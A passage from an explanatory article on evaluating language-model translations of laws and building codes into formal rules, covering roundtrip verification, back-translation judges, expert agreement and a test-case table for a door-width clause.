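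| Omits the North Sea | 2 | 93.75% | 100% | 50% |
| Omits the North Sea and wind farms | 4 | 81.25% | 100% | 25% |

The translation in the last row has the lowest agreement, but it finds every duty. Someone who follows it may send an unnecessary notification, while someone who follows the "never" translation may break the law. Which mistake is worse depends on the rule, so an evaluation should report recall and precision separately.

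Agreement also depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose 1,000 people use the portal, 600 of them have the duty, and 10 have turbines in the North Sea that meet the other three conditions. The "never" translation is now right for only 400 people (40%), while the one that omits the North Sea is right for 990 (99%). Graus gave every combination equal weight and acknowledges that this ignores how common each one is. Real cases give a better estimate of how many people a mistake affects. Testing every combination is a better way to find the mistake, because a small sample of real cases might contain no turbines in the North Sea.

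### Roundtrip verification

Most standards have no trusted formal version to use as a reference. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe a check that doesn't need one:

1. **Formalize.** A model writes the rule as a logical formula, using a fixed vocabulary for the subject.
2. **Translate back.** In a separate call, a model turns the formula into prose without seeing the original rule.
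3. **Formalize again.** Another call turns that prose into a second formula.
4. **Test equivalence.** The solver Z3 searches for a situation in which the two formulas differ. If none exists, the rule passes.
5. **Repair.** If the formulas differ, a model identifies the first of the three translations that changed the meaning. It repairs that translation, repeats the later ones and tests again, for up to three rounds.

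They tried this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law. The table shows the share of rules that passed:

| Translation and repair | Diagnosis | Traffic, before and after repair | Wildlife, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% → 85.3% | 62.3% → 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% → 82.7% | 67.1% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% → 90.7% | 67.1% → 94.7% |

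GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing which translation was at fault. It placed the error in the first translation in 83% of rounds on traffic law and 97% on wildlife law, so the system usually had to redo everything. This was largely because the prompt told it to check the translations in order and stop at the first problem. When prompted to consider all three together, it did so for only 9% of traffic rules and 16% of wildlife rules. Starting again from the original rule worked better than relying on GPT-5.2's diagnosis, with final pass rates of 84.7% and 85.5%.

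Passing means that the two formulas agree, not that either is faithful. Suppose a model formalizes clause 7.2 and forgets that doors within a dwelling are exempt:

1. The first formula requires every escape door to have the minimum width.
2. The prose accurately describes that formula, so it doesn't mention dwellings.
3. The second formula accurately represents the prose, so it has no exemption either.
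4. The solver finds no difference, and the rule passes.

The misreading persists because the original clause is not used after the first step. Any mistake in the first formula will pass the check if the next two translations are perfect. The check directly tests only those two translations, but it can provide indirect evidence about the first, because a rule that is hard to translate once may be mistranslated again.

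Repair has the same limitation. Claude attributed the error to the second or third translation in about three quarters of its traffic-law diagnoses. Repairing those translations doesn't change the first formula, which is the one a rule checker would use. Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% may therefore come from more accurate descriptions and second formulas rather than better rules.

Amrollahi and colleagues also used a small language model to compare the original rules with their back-translations. After repair, it classified the two versions as unrelated or contradictory 1.45 to 2.52 times as often for rules that failed the solver's test as for rules that passed. Across all the repair methods, it flagged about 16% of the rules that passed. Some of these were probably false alarms, since the model has trouble with legal wording.

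A blind human check was more reassuring but very small. One of the researchers judged 13 of 14 passing formulas and 8 of 11 failing ones fully faithful, and found only minor errors in the other four. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and most of the failures were false alarms about the first formula.

No repair method worked on 26 of the rules. In some, the fixed vocabulary lacked a term the rule needed, or the translations differed in their use of "and" and "or". In others, the back-translation turned an exception into a positive statement, which the second formula encoded with the opposite meaning. The models also did poorly on limits that depend on another value. Clause 7.2 has both an exception and a limit that depends on the number of people, so it could cause similar problems.

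### Comparing the description with the original rule

Comparing a description with the original text can reveal a stable misreading. If the wind turbine rule lost its North Sea condition, an accurate description would list three conditions, and a reader with the law at hand could see that the fourth was missing.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison. One model describes a formal statement without seeing the requirement behind it, and a second model compares the description with the requirement. In one example, a program was supposed to remove the first item from a list, but the formal statement specified removing the last. The description made the error obvious.

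The test of the method used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements from short programs and competition mathematics. Many test sets of this kind consist of correct statements and deliberately damaged ones, so a judge can do well just by spotting the edited ones. To prevent this, about a third of the pairs contained harmless edits, such as an added condition that is always true.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the method scored 88–93%, depending on the formal language. The score averages the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. When Sonnet saw the requirement and the formal statement together, it scored 80–84%, or 83–89% with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest judge tested, and when it had the list, the separate description changed its score by less than a percentage point. In that test,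 though, Gemini also saw the formal statement, which had lowered Sonnet's scores.

The describing model shouldn't see the requirement. When it did, the share of faulty statements the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, probably because the description reflected what the statement was supposed to mean.

The method missed 5.5% of faulty program specifications and 11.6% of faulty mathematical statements in Lean. It also rejected between 8% and 22% of faithful statements, depending on the language. If the Lean error rates held for a standard with 200 translated clauses, 20 of them wrong, the method would find about 18 of the errors and also flag about 23 correct clauses. An expert could review those 41 clauses more carefully than all 200, but about two errors would remain among the clauses the method accepted.

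Earlier evidence on back-translation is mixed. Amster and colleagues cite a study of mathematical translations in which back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for direct comparison. *SemantEq* cites another in which a back-translation judge and human reviewers disagreed widely. None of these studies tested long standards with tables and cross-references.

Names in the code can also mislead the describing model. If a function called `clear_width` measures the distance between the door frames, a model given only the name will describe the rule as a requirement for clear width. The description will match clause 7.2 even though the program passes doors that are too narrow.

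### How far experts agree

Expert review is the usual standard for judging the other methods, but experts disagree too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of mathematical translations, even though mathematical statements are usually more precise than laws. One disagreement was over whether a translation had to state a property that the formal language already guaranteed.

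Legal judgments also vary between people, as they did among the annotators of confidentiality agreements in the study by Wang and colleagues. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three people with legal training judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is too low for strong conclusions, according to the paper.

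Reviewers can agree more without being more correct. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) had people with legal training turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Checking the code against the programming language's rules and conventions made the participants' versions more similar, but the participants still had trouble interpreting the law. If two coders use the same names and layout, their rules will look more alike even if both have misread an exception.

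The errors a reviewer can catch also depend on what the reviewer is shown. A lawyer who reads a formula can notice a missing condition but may not know how the program measures a door. If the lawyer sees only one case and its result, they learn little about the rest of the rule, as Vernie and Grabmair caution about the stories they generate for reviewers. For example, the "never" translation of the wind turbine rule would look correct to anyone who reviewed only a turbine in the North Sea.

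Replacing the experts with a model judge is cheaper, but the judge can be less capable than the models it grades. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol later reviewed GPT-5.2's 54 rejections and found real translation errors in only 4. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but Lean proofs also showed that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent. Without the review, someone could have mistaken the judge's errors for translation errors.

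### A test set for clause 7.2

A good test set for clause 7.2 should include a case for each way a translation is likely to go wrong. The clause requires 850 mm of clear width for up to 60 people and 1,050 mm for more. The table assumes the code also has clause 1.4, which lets the authority approve equivalent solutions. Unless otherwise noted, the doors have a single leaf, aren't in a dwelling and open in the direction of escape.

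| Door | Expected result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people, 850 mm | PASS | "More than 850" instead of "at least 850", or the higher limit starting at 60 people |
| 60 people, 849 mm | FAIL | A tolerance of several millimeters |
| 61 people, 1,049 mm | FAIL | The lower limit applied to every door |
| 61 people, 1,050 mm | PASS | "More than 1,050" instead of "at least 1,050" |
| 40 people, 900 mm between frames, 840 mm clear | FAIL | The wrong way of measuring width |
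| 100 people, two leaves that together give 1,200 mm | PASS | Only one leaf measured |
| 40 people, 900 mm, opens against the direction of escape | PASS, with a note | "Should" treated as "shall" |
| Within a dwelling, 800 mm | NOT APPLICABLE | A missing exception |
| Within a dwelling, 800 mm, opens against the direction of escape | NOT APPLICABLE, with a note | The exception extended to the recommendation |
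| 40 people, 820 mm, approved for up to 40 | PASS BY APPROVAL | Clause 1.4 left out |
| 55 people, the same door and approval | FAIL | The approval's conditions left out |

At least some of these cases should be digital models of doors, not just numbers, because a test that supplies "840 mm" as the clear width doesn't check how the program measures the door. Anand and colleagues' tests of door height included a framed door that was tall enough overall but whose opening was too low, and a carved door whose raised ribs could make a program underestimate the height of the opening. A width test could use a thick door that blocks part of the opening even when fully open.

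Missing data need their own cases:

| Known facts | Missing fact | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people, not in a dwelling | Width | NO RESULT |
| 900 mm, not in a dwelling | Number of people | NO RESULT |
| 1,100 mm, not in a dwelling | Number of people | PASS |
| 800 mm, not in a dwelling | Number of people | FAIL |
| Within a dwelling | Width | NOT APPLICABLE |

The third and fourth cases have definite answers because 1,100 mm is enough for any number of people and 800 mm is never enough. The earlier pseudocode for this clause would report NO RESULT for both because it checks for missing data before it compares widths. This is a minor fault for the wide door, but the designer of the narrow one could spend time counting people when the door has to change anyway.

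Whoever writes the expected results should derive them from the clause before seeing the program's output. They can check the test set by planting mistakes in a correct translation, such as deleting the dwelling exception. If every test still passes, the set needs another case. They should also try harmless rewrites of the translation, which shouldn't change any results. Testing a thousand ordinary office doors, each 950 mm wide and serving 30 people, would reveal none of the mistakes in the first table.

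A random sample of real doors is still useful because it may reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant. It can also give a rough limit on the error rate. If a program gets all 300 doors in a random sample right, its error rate on similar doors is probably below about 1% (3 divided by 300, at 95% confidence). The developers shouldn't see these doors while they are changing the program.

The last group consists of cases that experts dispute, such as the front door of a flat that opens onto a shared staircase, or a motorized door that opens wider when the fire alarm sounds. To find more, the testers can use a solver to list cases on which two translations differ. They can also give borderline cases to several models and send experts the ones on which the models disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some evidence for using models this way. Experts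 who had classified texts for earlier research agreed with one another 93% of the time where models largely agreed, but only 60% where models disagreed. The testers should still add their own cases, because models can agree on a question that the standard leaves open.

Several experts should judge each disputed door separately, and the testers should record how the experts split in the test set. A 3–2 vote shouldn't become a PASS. Unless someone with authority has decided the question, the expected result is REFER, meaning the program sends the case to a person. A program that refers every door would get every disputed case right, so the testers also need to count how many settled cases it refers. If the building authority later decides that the flat's front door isn't within the dwelling, the expected result for an 800 mm door changes from REFER to FAIL, and the testers should record the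 date of that decision in the test set.
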